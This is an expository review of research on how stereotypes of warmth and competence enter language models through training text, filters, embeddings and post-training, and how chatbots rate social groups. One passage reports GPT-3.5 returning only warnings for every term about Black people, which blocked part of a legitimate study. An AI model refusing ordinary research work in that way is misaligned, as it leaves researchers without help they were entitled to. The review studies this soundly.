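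The competence scores come from an earlier set of ratings of dominance, which is closer to power than to ability. More seriously, the words near a group's name may not describe the group. A post condemning an attack on a synagogue, for example, mentions Jews and contains many words that score low on warmth, but those words describe the attack. Mohammad warns against treating the scores as measures of what writers feel. Most current methods still rely on word lists, so *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) offers a dataset of whole sentences scored for warmth and competence.

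Posts on X also aren't a training corpus, though some corpora contain similar material. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, measured how often words occur together in samples of the corpora used to train two families of open models, OLMo and Pythia. They used pointwise mutual information, log [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))], where *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that words *x* and *y* occur together. It is zero if the words occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. For a sentence about Italians, for example, the researchers could compare how strongly "Italy" is associated with "lazy" and with "diligent".

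The more the corpus favoured the stereotypical word, the more the model tended to favour it too. This correlation suggests that pairings in the corpus influence the model, but it doesn't show that the corpus favours stereotypes overall, because it could also appear in a corpus where most pairings went against the stereotype.

Evidence of hostile pairings also comes from LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images that developers use to train models on pictures and text. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) examined images associated with 63 words about crime. In these images, the share of people classified as Middle Eastern was about three times as high as usual, the share classified as Black was 51% higher, and the share classified as White was 22% lower. This may reflect a stereotype of Middle Eastern and Black people as criminals, but some of the people pictured may be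 victims, since a caption about a bombing uses much the same words whether the photograph shows the bomber or the victims.

### Who writes the text

Web pages rarely describe their authors, so Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page. Three-quarters belonged to organisations. Most of the sites whose location the researchers could identify were from the United States or the United Kingdom, and the individuals most often worked in the arts, entertainment or media. The researchers didn't study race or gender, because people seldom state them on such pages.

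In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find documents written mainly in African American Language in 12 open corpora or samples of them. Many Black Americans use this variety of English, which has its own grammar. In "he be driving", for example, "be" marks a habit. Such documents made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in 11 of the corpora or samples, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational pages.

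Even these figures are probably too high. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts that the classifier had selected from C4, a widely used corpus based on Common Crawl. Among texts for which the classifier was at least 90% confident, they found features of African American Language in only 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. However, Black Americans also write a great deal in standard English, so the share of text in African American Language doesn't measure the share they wrote.

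The readers thought that 51% of the C4 texts with these features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to be by a human. The rest included forum posts that exaggerated the dialect and advertisements that borrowed it, such as one telling readers to "ball out" by clicking a link. About 12% of the documents that the classifier found in C4 overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. Even authentic lyrics are a poor guide to how people talk to their colleagues or their doctor.

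The readers also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes. This figure is unreliable because their agreement was no better than chance (a kappa of −0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much better on whether a native speaker had written a text (0.62), so the finding about authenticity is more reliable, though it still rests on the impressions of three people.

### What filters remove

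Before training, developers filter the text for quality, language and offensive content. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters on web pages and found that 13 were more likely to keep text in the English associated with White Americans than text in African American Language. Developers often train a quality filter to recognise text that resembles Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users have linked to, so it penalises people who write differently even if it doesn't look for race.

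Lucy and colleagues found a similar pattern for occupations. When they used a replica of the quality filter for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, they lost 33% of the pages from home inspectors' websites. When they kept only the top 10%, 38% of news correspondents' pages remained. Pages from people in less prestigious occupations generally scored lower, though the relationship was weak. An earlier study that they describe found that GPT-3's filter favoured school newspapers from wealthier and more urban areas.

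Some results do not favour dominant groups. Quality filters favoured individuals over organisations, and Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's wealth and the scores of its pages. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's tests, a quality filter removed 45% of mentions of Western men and 33% of mentions of Western women, but a list of banned sexual words removed 2.3% of mentions of Western men and 4.2% of mentions of Western women. The women whose mentions this and similar filters removed were often pornographic actors, so the developers intended some of this difference.

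Filters for offensive content can also remove people's own descriptions of themselves. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. One filter, a list of sexual words, flagged 77% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. One flagged sentence praised a "baby dyke" and a drag queen as the most compelling characters in a work. Two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged text they read, but the researchers had chosen many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

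Stereotypes in language models probably don't come mainly from a few offensive sources that developers could remove. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models trained on different mixtures of data and found similar patterns of bias in all of them. Leaving Reddit out of one corpus reduced the model's gender stereotyping, but its results for race improved on one test and worsened on the other. Strict quality filtering raised the stereotype score by 3.7 percentage points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

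### Imbalance or a dominant group's view

Word counts are a poor way to find out what a corpus's writers believe, because writers tend to mention what readers wouldn't assume. They may write "female surgeon" but just "surgeon" for a man. A novelist may state a character's race only if the character isn't White. Counts of the word "White" then miss many White people, while descriptions of Black people are easier to find but may lean towards whatever the writer thought worth mentioning. Charlesworth and colleagues suspect that class also often goes unstated unless someone is extremely rich.

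Counts also include quotations, so an essay that repeats a racist slogan to refute it adds another pairing of the group with the insult. Nearly all these studies use English text, so they provide little evidence about, for example, how writers in Hindi describe castes. Most tests for bias are also only in English, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*.

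The imbalances in the counts of names and in the number of traits closest to White men could reflect a dominant group's view, but they could also result from a fair description of a society in which White men hold most of the prominent positions. The gap between rich and poor in positive traits is stronger evidence of a dominant group's view, because it remains after the researchers equalised the number of traits. But rich people needn't have written the text that favours them. In 2002, minority respondents reported much the same stereotypes as White respondents, and writers who are poor may likewise use "poor" in unflattering contexts.

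The findings on authorship support the claim more directly. If half of the apparent African American Language in a corpus comes from advertisers, imitators and machines, a model learns partly from outsiders' versions of how Black people talk. The filters then make genuine examples rarer. This evidence fits Hill Collins's argument that dominant institutions control which portrayals circulate, though the evidence is more about how people speak than about which traits others assign to them.

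A direct test would compare what different groups write about each other. Mohammad did this with Canadians and Americans. Canadians' posts associated Canada with more warmth and competence than the United States. Americans' posts associated their own country with more competence but Canada with more warmth. The same comparison between employers and domestic workers, in a corpus that developers train models on, would show whether a model learns mainly from the employers' perspective.

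## How a model learns trait associations from text

A language model learns by predicting the next word in text, whether an employer or a domestic worker wrote it. It comes to associate groups with traits because some words appear near a group's name more often than others. To check whether these associations match those in the training corpus, researchers need to measure how strongly the corpus connects two words.

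### Counting words that occur together

Raw co-occurrence counts are a poor measure of association because common words occur near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Yahia and colleagues used on the OLMo and Pythia corpora, corrects for this by comparing the count with the one expected by chance.

Suppose a researcher divides a corpus into 1,000,000 short stretches of text, or windows. The name of a small ethnic group occurs in 2,000 of them, the word "lazy" in 5,000, and both in 40. If the two words were unrelated, "lazy" would occur in 0.5% of the windows that mention the group, the same rate as in the whole corpus, and 10 windows would contain both. The ratio of the actual number to the expected number is 4. PMI is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, so here it is 2.

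A larger group's name might occur in 100,000 windows, 500 of which also contain "lazy". That is exactly the number expected by chance, so the PMI is 0. Someone who read the whole corpus would see "lazy" near the larger group's name in 500 windows and near the small group's in only 40, but by PMI only the small group is associated with laziness.

The same ratio matters when a model learns to predict words. In the example, "lazy" occurs in 2% of the windows that mention the small group, compared with 0.5% of all windows, so training pushes the model to make "lazy" more likely after the group's name.

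PMI is unreliable for rare words. If the group's name occurred in 20 windows and the trait in 50, the number of windows expected to contain both by chance would be 0.001, and a single one would produce a PMI of almost 10. This is a problem when studying subordinate groups that seldom appear in a corpus.

### Axes of warmth and competence

Word embeddings can capture associations between words that never occur together. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists of numbers, so "lazy" and "idle" end up close together even if no sentence contains both. Text that only calls a group's members idle can therefore also associate the group with laziness.

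Researchers can treat each list as a point in space. To build a warmth axis, they average the points for warm words, such as "friendly" and "sincere", and the points for cold words, such as "selfish" and "dishonest", then draw a line from the cold average to the warm one. They build a competence axis the same way from words such as "smart" and "ignorant". A word's position along each axis is its warmth or competence score.

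In *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021) tested such axes on 3,159 words that an existing dictionary had classified. The best embeddings, trained on 600 billion tokens of Common Crawl, put about 85% of the words on the correct side. The researchers then placed 24 groups on the axes, and 67% fell in the quadrant that earlier psychological research had predicted. For example, grandfathers came out as warm but incompetent, and managers as competent but cold.

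But Fraser and colleagues used words that online workers had written when asked for a stereotype of each group, rather than looking up the groups' names in the embeddings. The result shows that the axes can sort stereotypes people supply, but not whether the web text itself linked those groups to those traits.

Embeddings of this kind are now mostly of historical interest, because they give each word a single fixed list of numbers. A modern language model calculates a new list each time a word appears, depending on the surrounding text. *Profiling Bias in LLMs* (Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues, 2024) built warmth and competence axes inside twelve language models and placed 100 female and 100 male names on them, using neutral sentences such as "This is Mary". In most models, female names scored higher on warmth and male names higher on competence. In GPT-Neo, female names scored higher on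 both, and in OLMo the difference in competence wasn't statistically significant.

When Schuster and colleagues replaced the names with nine words for each gender, such as "aunt" and "uncle", the four Llama models showed a significant gender difference only in warmth. Llama's competence gap may therefore have had more to do with the names than with gender itself. None of the twelve models had more than 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

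### When the associations appear

Embeddings show that a model has an association, but not when the model learned it. To find out, Yahia and colleagues tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Most companies don't publish these, but the developers of OLMo 2 and Pythia do. The researchers used OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and a Pythia model with 1 billion. They also compared models trained from different random starting points and on different corpora, which brought the total to more than 780 checkpoints.

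They used two collections of sentence pairs, CrowS-Pairs (1,677 pairs) and StereoSet (2,106). One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype, such as that old people can't learn new tricks, and the other reverses it, in this case by saying the same of young people. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotypical sentence the higher probability, after adjusting for length. The table shows CrowS-Pairs scores for the smallest OLMo 2 model, whose first and longest stage of training took about 1.9 million steps.

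| Type of stereotype | Untrained | Step 10,000 | Step 130,000 | End of first stage | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 46% | 55% | 58% | 60% | 60% |
| Gender | 57% | 60% | 63% | 65% | 66% |
| Class and occupation | 47% | 68% | 63% | 71% | 71% |
| Race | 53% | 56% | 58% | 59% | 56% |
| Religion | 21% | 34% | 43% | 43% | 44% |

Yahia and colleagues found that the score rose most sharply in the first 130,000 steps, about 7% of this stage. Most of that rise happened in the first 10,000 steps, about 0.5% of the stage. They think stereotypes appear this early because stereotypes are frequent word combinations, which a model has to learn in order to write fluently.

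Across the checkpoints from this stage, the overall bias score correlated at 0.90 with the model's ability to predict the last word of a passage. This correlation is weaker evidence for the proposed explanation than it seems, because both measures rose quickly and then levelled off, and any two measures that do so will be strongly correlated, whatever caused the rise.

The untrained model's parameters are random, so it can't have learned any stereotypes, yet it preferred the stereotypical sentence in only 21% of the pairs about religion. This must come from the wording of the sentences. The change since the start of training is therefore more informative than the distance from 50%, which is not a reliable neutral point. The scores for class and religion changed most among the types in the table, although the religion score never reached 50%.

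Small differences between models may also be due to chance. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training text. The models' overall CrowS-Pairs scores were within 4 percentage points of each other, but their scores on the physical appearance category, which has only 72 pairs, varied by 19 points.

### What post-training leaves in place

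Post-training hardly changed the overall score. Yahia and colleagues also looked inside the models to see whether post-training had changed how the models produced their preferences. They added random noise to the word for the group, which disrupted the model's preference for one sentence over the other. They then restored the model's original calculations, one location at a time, to see which ones brought the preference back.

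The same locations in the model mattered before and after post-training. Calculations copied from the earlier model into the assistant restored the preference about as well as the assistant's own calculations did. The strength of the preferences changed slightly, but not consistently. Stereotypes about professions became 14% stronger in OLMo 2 and 9% weaker in Llama 3.2.

This supports the suspicion that an assistant can learn to give polite answers while keeping the associations it learned earlier. But the three models in this comparison had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Leading companies post-train much larger models, with methods they don't fully disclose, so the result may not apply to those models.

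### Changing the text and training again

Yahia and colleagues also checked when the models' preferences began to correlate with word pairings in the training corpora. They counted a group and a trait as paired if they appeared within 40 words of each other, and controlled for word frequency and sentence length.

The untrained models showed no such correlation. By step 2,000 the correlation was statistically significant for both OLMo 2 and Pythia, on both collections of sentences, and in OLMo 2 it lasted through post-training. One would expect this timing if the models were learning from co-occurrence. But with around 2,000 pairs, even a correlation of 0.05 would be statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't show that the models follow the corpus closely.

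A correlation also can't show that the co-occurrences cause the preference. A corpus that often puts a group's name near "lazy" probably also contains stories in which members of the group avoid work, and the model could have learned from those. The sentence pairs may also be unreliable. Online workers wrote them, and Zhang and colleagues warn that such material varies in quality and can reflect its writers' biases.

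To test whether training text causes a model's associations, researchers have to change the text and retrain the model. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues did this in *Rewriting History* (2025), using OLMo 2 models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. They gave the model sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked whom the pronoun referred to. They then selected cases where the model answered correctly only when the pronoun fitted the profession's stereotype.

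The researchers then went back to an earlier checkpoint and trained the model on an altered version of the next batch. In every document that mentioned one of these professions, they changed all the stereotypical pronouns to the other gender. For comparison, they also retrained the model on the original batch. The altered text reduced the bias in both models, for professions associated with men and with women, even though some of the changed pronouns referred to someone else.

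The experiment tested only associations with pronouns, over a short stretch of early training. But its result agrees with that of an earlier experiment by Biderman and colleagues (2023), who swapped pronouns late in Pythia's training. Together, they provide much better evidence than the correlation does that word patterns in a corpus cause a model's stereotypes.

Another experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues suggests that co-occurrence is not the only cause of this learning. They removed every document in a batch that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". The models learned fewer of these facts, but their accuracy was still at least 30 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common answer would give. Learning stopped only when the researchers removed every document that mentioned either part, which meant replacing between 17% and 44% of the batch.

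If stereotypes work like facts in this respect, deleting every passage that calls a group lazy would weaken the association but not remove it. The model could still learn it from earlier text or from related words. Deleting everything that mentions the group would be worse, because the model would learn nothing about its members.

Developers can try to reduce gender bias by adding training text instead of deleting it. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) trained existing models further on passages with the gender changed, and added context so that the passages resembled ordinary training text. This reduced gender bias on standard tests without making the models worse at predicting words.

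### Removing warmth and competence

Swapping pronouns works for gender, but a developer would need a new word list for every other group. In *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model*, Omrani, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) looked for a method that didn't name any groups. They reasoned that if all stereotypes vary along warmth and competence, removing those two dimensions from word embeddings should reduce bias against every group at once.

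Each dimension was built from 15 pairs of opposed words, such as "able" and "unable". The simplest way to remove a dimension is linear projection, *w*′ = *w* − ⟨*w*, *v*⟩*v*, where *w* is a word's list of numbers, *v* is the dimension's direction, and ⟨*w*, *v*⟩ is the word's position along it. This sets every word's position on that dimension to zero. A variant, partial projection, aims to make this change to words such as "nurse" while leaving unchanged the words that define the contrast, such as "man" and "woman".

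To measure bias, Omrani and colleagues ranked professions by how close they were to words for one group, ranked them again for the opposite group, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the professions come in the same order for both groups. The table shows the results for partial projection.

| Bias | Original embeddings | After removing the group dimension | After removing warmth and competence |
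|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Race | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Age | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Warmth and competence worked almost as well as dimensions made for each group, but the results are mixed evidence that embeddings store stereotypes along the lines Fiske described. If the stereotypes had been mainly on those two axes, linear projection, which removes the axes more thoroughly, should have removed most of them. It barely helped. The correlation stayed at 0.83 for gender and rose only to 0.74 for race and 0.34 for age.

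One possible explanation is that the formula for partial projection also adds the same average vector to every word. This makes the words more alike, which could bring the two rankings closer together whichever axis the researchers removed. Repeating the procedure with an unrelated axis, such as wet and dry, would show how much of the improvement was due to warmth and competence.

The method also damaged the embeddings, lowering their score on a standard analogy test from 0.39 to 0.29. Removing gender, race and age together lowered the score more, to 0.25. Some loss is to be expected, because a model must distinguish "able" from "unable" to use either word.

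Omrani and colleagues cite a reason for caution. Gonen and Goldberg found in 2019 that most words keep their positions relative to one another after researchers remove a gender axis. "Nurse" could therefore lose its place on the axis and still be close to other stereotypically female professions. Trait associations seem to be spread over many dimensions, so removing one or two mostly hides the associations rather than eliminating them.

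*A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model* (2022) extended the approach to language models by training them further. The procedure assumes that models represent every minority group as cold and incompetent. This simplifies the programming but leaves out the main finding of the 2002 surveys, that many subordinate groups are stereotyped as warm.

More recent work has found similar directions in language models. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identifies a direction for expertise, and shifting a model's calculations along it changed how often the model hired applicants. The internal signals that affected hiring differed between demographic groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. A model can therefore have an association that doesn't show in one kind of decision but might still affect another.

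### Stereotypes without a motive

In Fiske's theory, people stereotype their subordinates because they don't need them, have too much else to attend to, or want to dominate them. None of these reasons applies to a model in training, which has no rank over anyone. It can still learn that writers call servants loyal but simple, even though it gains nothing from the servants' loyalty. Training can thus reproduce the content of a stereotype without the process that Fiske thought caused it.

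*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) describes a similar effect in economic decisions. In four studies, GPT-4o and Qwen tended to follow other people's choices, even when the prompt made clear that those choices didn't reflect their preferences. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that scientific papers about human biases can become self-fulfilling when models learn from them. The same could happen with psychology articles on stereotypes, which repeat the stereotypes they study.

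If models stereotyped by the same process as people, their stereotypes should resemble human ones even when there are no examples to copy. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with abstract art and inkblots, which have no agreed meaning. People and two models, GPT-4o mini and a Llama model, described the images and predicted what members of various social groups would see in them. The models' stereotypes differed from the human ones in strength, structure and content. Both models are small, and larger ones might match people more closely, but the result fits the view that models mostly draw on associations they have already learned.

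One objection is that the text a model learns from already reflects its writers' motives. A slave owner who described enslaved people as simple and contented had a reason for doing so, and his description is just as misleading when a model repeats it. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) reports that models trained further on partisan American tweets adopted the biases in those tweets. So a model without motives of its own can still produce text that serves someone else's.

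A model also depends somewhat on people, because human raters help decide which answers post-training reinforces. This makes its position more like an employee's than a boss's. On Fiske's theory, this dependence should lead to close attention to what the raters want, and it gives no reason to neglect subordinate groups.

Models can also form new stereotypes, which is a more serious problem for the idea that they only inherit them. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models play a hiring game that psychologists had used with people. The player fills 40 vacancies in a fictional city, choosing each time among candidates from four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. After each choice, the player learns whether the new employee succeeded. Every candidate has a 90% chance of success in every job, but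 the player doesn't know that.

The jobs were of four types, combining high or low warmth with high or low competence. Wu and colleagues measured how strongly the player confined each group to particular job types, from 0 (an even spread) to 2 (one type per group). Random hiring scored 0.25 and people scored 0.84, while the leading models of 2025 averaged 1.39. Newer and larger models separated the groups more than older and smaller ones did. The jobs each group got varied from game to game, so the models can't simply have learned from their training text that the Weki, for example, make good janitors.

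These stereotypes come from experience, but they don't require power or a motive to dominate. Once a Tufa has succeeded as a doctor, a player who wants successful hires has little reason to try anyone else. As in stereotyping by default, the player stops looking for information that could correct a first impression. When the researchers lowered the chance of success to 10%, most models separated the groups less.

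Guo and Xu (2025), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, come closer to testing the effect of power. They simulated workplaces in which identical AI agents, known only by numbers, did various jobs with the same 80% chance of success. Afterwards, the agents judged which jobs suited which colleagues. An index of how strongly they associated particular agents with particular kinds of job averaged about 0.7 when a program assigned the jobs at random and 0.9 when another agent acted as the boss.

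This result may reflect power, or it may reflect the job assignments, since a boss who keeps giving agent 3 the same job gives everyone else a reason to associate agent 3 with it. The study also looks at individuals rather than groups. A better test would fix all the assignments in advance and change only whether the instructions put an agent in charge.

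## Whether models rate groups by warmth and competence as people do

A model's internal trait associations don't show what a chatbot will write when someone asks it about welfare recipients or retired people. To find out, researchers have adapted the surveys that psychologists use with people. They question models in three main ways, each of which can miss something.

### Three ways of asking

Researchers can ask a model to rate how friendly or capable a group is, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings are easy to compare with people's, but models often give many groups the same number. In *SCoUT*, Wu, Li and Xue (2026) examined ratings of 98 groups and found that more than a third had identical warmth scores. As in surveys of people, a scale also covers only the traits the researcher included.

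With free description, the researcher asks for words that describe the group and looks them up in a dictionary that classifies "friendly" as high in warmth and "stupid" as low in competence. This lets other topics come up, but single words lose their context. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* includes a post that asks believers to leave so that a meeting can continue "for the grown ups only". The post received the lowest possible score for the competence of religious people, although no word in it means "stupid". Using a language model to do the scoring isn't reliable yet. On a seven-point scale, GPT-5.2 matched the human competence score exactly for only 28% of the test sentences without examples to follow. Human raters also agreed less about competence than about trust, so the task itself is part of the difficulty.

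In a forced comparison, the researcher names two groups and asks the model which is warmer. This breaks the ties that rating scales produce, but it creates a difference even if the model would otherwise treat the two groups alike. The results are also only relative, so the model might still describe the lowest-ranked group kindly.

### Repeating the 2002 survey with chatbots

Jeoung, Ge and Diesner (2023), in *STEREOMAP*, gave Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003 much the same rating questions that Fiske and colleagues had given people. As in the original survey, they asked for society's view of each group, not for personal beliefs.

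The answers showed mixed stereotypes. GPT-3.5 and Bard both put Asians, Jews and rich people in a cluster rated more competent than warm. All three models put elderly people in a cluster rated more warm than competent, and homeless people in one rated low on both. But Bard grouped Muslims with Christians and middle-class people, while human respondents had placed Muslims in the middle on both dimensions. All three models also gave the highest pity ratings to the cluster that was low on both, whereas the students in 2002 had given slightly higher pity ratings to the warm but incompetent groups.

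The 2002 results had been public for two decades when companies trained these models, so a model could have learned them from psychology articles. Jeoung and colleagues also asked the models to explain their ratings of each group's economic success. Bard tended to cite salary figures and research organisations, while the OpenAI models more often mentioned media and public perception. But these explanations are also generated text and may not describe how a model arrived at its rating.

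### Fourteen dimensions

In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) used free description to find out what else models associate with groups. They asked GPT-3.5, Mixtral 8x7B and the base model of Llama 3 8B for 50 single words that most Americans would use to describe a group. The prompts covered 87 groups under 1,366 names, such as "wealthy" and "millionaire" for rich people. The researchers then sorted the words by meaning, using cluster analysis and dictionaries.

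Fourteen dimensions covered between 88% and 94% of the words the models associated with groups. Warmth and competence, which make up four of the fourteen (sociability, morality, ability and assertiveness), covered about 54% of the words for GPT-3.5 and Mixtral and 63% for Llama. The other dimensions included status, beliefs, appearance, emotions and health. Fiske's two dimensions were the most common topics, as they are among people, but a study limited to them would miss more than a third of the models' associations.

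The models matched people closely on how often each dimension came up, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.96. They matched less well on direction, meaning whether the words fell at the high or the low end of a dimension (0.56 to 0.60), and weakly on how positive or negative the words were (0.11 to 0.27).

All these figures compare averages across the 87 groups. A correlation of 0.94 shows that the models, like people, mention ability more often than health, but not that they use the same words for immigrants as people do. The table gives the average direction for six dimensions, from −1 (all words at the low end) to 1 (all at the high end).

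| Dimension | People | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral | Llama 3 base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Assertiveness | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Morality | −0.09 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.14 |
| Sociability | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.45 | −0.14 |
| Health | −0.75 | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Deviance | −0.52 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

The Llama base model described groups' ability, morality and sociability much as people did, while the two chatbots were much more complimentary. Nicolas and Caliskan suspect that post-training explains the difference, which is plausible, but the models come from different companies, so the comparison doesn't isolate post-training. Although GPT-3.5 was more complimentary overall, it still described poor people more negatively than rich people on most dimensions.

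Deviance accounts for most of the mismatch in direction. Without it, the correlations would be between 0.85 and 0.93. People mostly described groups as ordinary on this dimension, while all three models mostly described them as unusual. The dictionary puts "unique" and "weird" at the same end, so some of the models' descriptions may be compliments.

### What a stereotype is mostly about

Two groups can get the same ratings and still have different stereotypes. Americans rate nurses and doctors as about equally warm and equally competent, but when they describe these groups in their own words, they mostly use words about warmth for nurses and words about competence for doctors. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, use "representativeness" to mean the share of a group's stereotype that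 concerns a given dimension.

GPT-3.5 showed similar differences. Its words for unemployed people and welfare recipients were about equally cold, but words about warmth or coldness made up a larger share of those for welfare recipients. Blue-collar and white-collar workers scored about the same for direction on competence, but competence was a bigger part of the white-collar stereotype. The competence words for Hispanic surnames were as favourable as those for White surnames, but made up 31% of the words, compared with 43% for White surnames. Across all groups, direction explained only about 5% of the variation in how central warmth was, and 6% for competence.

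A score for direction on competence can miss paternalistic stereotypes. Suppose a model describes cleaners as kind, cheerful and loyal, and the only competence word it uses is "efficient". Because that word is positive, the cleaners would get a high score, but a reader would think of them as nice people with no particular abilities. Correcting the model by replacing "stupid" with "clever" wouldn't fix this.

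Representativeness also affected how favourably GPT-3.5 rated groups overall. Whether a group was stereotyped as competent or incompetent predicted its overall rating when competence was central to the stereotype, but made no significant difference when competence was peripheral.

The same study compared GPT-3.5 with people group by group, a harder test than comparing averages. For direction, its correlation with human answers was 0.35 on warmth and 0.50 on competence; for representativeness, it was 0.44 and 0.50. SBERT, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, had correlations of only 0.12 and 0.18 for direction. GPT-3.5 therefore reproduced the stereotypes of particular groups moderately well, but far less closely than one might infer from the figure of 0.94.

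Nicolas and Caliskan had to leave Black people out of the comparison because GPT-3.5 returned only warnings for every term referring to them. The omission matters because the group is central to American research on stereotypes.

### Survey answers and stories about sexual minorities

Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, asked 97 people and three models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 2 7B) the same kinds of questions about women, men, nonbinary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and heterosexual people. Respondents rated each group, chose the trait that best described it, and listed their own words for it, all from society's point of view.

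People, GPT-3.5 and Llama all rated women as the warmest group and men as the most competent. They rated sexual and gender minorities as less competent, and also tended to rank bisexual and nonbinary people low on warmth. Gemini was the exception, with warmth and competence ratings that were nearly the reverse of each other. The models ranked the groups in a similar way to people but rated them less negatively. Their average ratings all fell between 3 and 4, while people's ranged from 2 to 4.

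Some of this politeness came from the study's design. People choosing the trait that fit best could pick negative ones such as "cold", but Ostrow and Lopez left these off the models' list because the models generally refused to use them. Gemini also refused about a third of the prompts in early tests, and the researchers switched off its safety settings for the main study.

The free descriptions include stereotypes that the more polite ratings leave out. People most often described both nonbinary and bisexual people as "confused". GPT-3.5 most often used "inclusive" for nonbinary people and "fluid" for bisexual people, but "misunderstood" was also among its top five words for bisexual people. People and models also called minority groups "brave" or "resilient". The researchers' method counts such words as competence, although the words allude to the discrimination these groups have faced.

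Ostrow and Lopez then asked the models for character descriptions and short stories, which are closer to what users request. The models used more warmth words than competence words for most groups. The groups' relative competence still followed the survey, but the overall match was weaker.

The plots revealed more than the word counts. In one story, villagers condemn a bisexual character as "a threat to the village's morals". In another, people whisper and glance sideways at a nonbinary character. A writer can describe prejudice without sharing it, and readers may well side with the character against the villagers. But if most stories about bisexual people are about rejection, the models are portraying them mainly as people who suffer, which is also a stereotype and one that a score for warmth and competence won't detect.

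### Thirty-four regions of China

These studies used old models and mostly asked them for society's view of American groups. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (July 2026), Di, Yang and colleagues asked six newer models for their own "default impression" of people from each of China's 34 provincial-level regions. Three of the models were Chinese (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus and GLM-5.2) and three were American (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). Each model rated every region on four warmth traits, such as friendliness, and four competence traits, such as intelligence.

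In all six models, regions that ranked higher on warmth tended to rank lower on competence. The correlation ranged from −0.56 for Gemini to −0.16 for GPT-5.4 and was statistically significant in every model except GPT-5.4.

A negative correlation means that many regions rank high on one dimension and low on the other, which is the kind of mixed pattern that Fiske and colleagues described in 2002. If the models simply favoured some regions over others, those regions would score high on both dimensions and the correlation would be positive. Charlesworth and colleagues found such a halo effect in word embeddings, which associated rich people with both warmth and competence.

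The stereotype content model doesn't predict a negative correlation between warmth and competence for every set of groups. Americans rate homeless people low on both dimensions and middle-class people high on both, so a list that includes both groups could easily produce a positive correlation. A list of provinces is less likely to include a group rated as low on both as homeless people are. Di and colleagues compared the language models with economic statistics rather than a survey of Chinese respondents. The results therefore show that the models' stereotypes have a human-like structure, but not that people in China hold the same view of each region.

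The models ranked the regions similarly. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.88 for competence and 0.76 for warmth, and each model's rankings were similar for Chinese and English prompts. People disagree much more about warmth, because they tend to see groups like themselves as warmer. A model learns from text by people from many regions, so these biases may partly cancel out.

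### Comparing groups in pairs

Wu, Li and Xue used forced comparison to place 98 groups on a common scale. They named two groups, asked which was warmer or more competent, and repeated each question with the groups in both orders. To turn the choices into scores, they used a method that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. It assumes that each group *i* has a score *u*ᵢ and some random noise σᵢ, and that the probability of choosing group *i* over group *j* is

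Φ((*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two groups have equal scores, the model should choose each half the time. If the gap equals the combined noise in the denominator, it should choose the higher one about 84% of the time. A computer then finds the scores that best fit all the choices.

Wu, Li and Xue tested the scores on comparisons they had held back. For the largest models, when the prompt asked for reasoning first, the scores predicted about 96% to 98% of the choices on competence and 90% to 95% on warmth. A small DeepSeek model without the reasoning prompt was much less consistent, and the scores predicted 69% of its choices on warmth. The models also ranked the groups in much the same order, with average correlations of 0.97 for competence and 0.92 for warmth.

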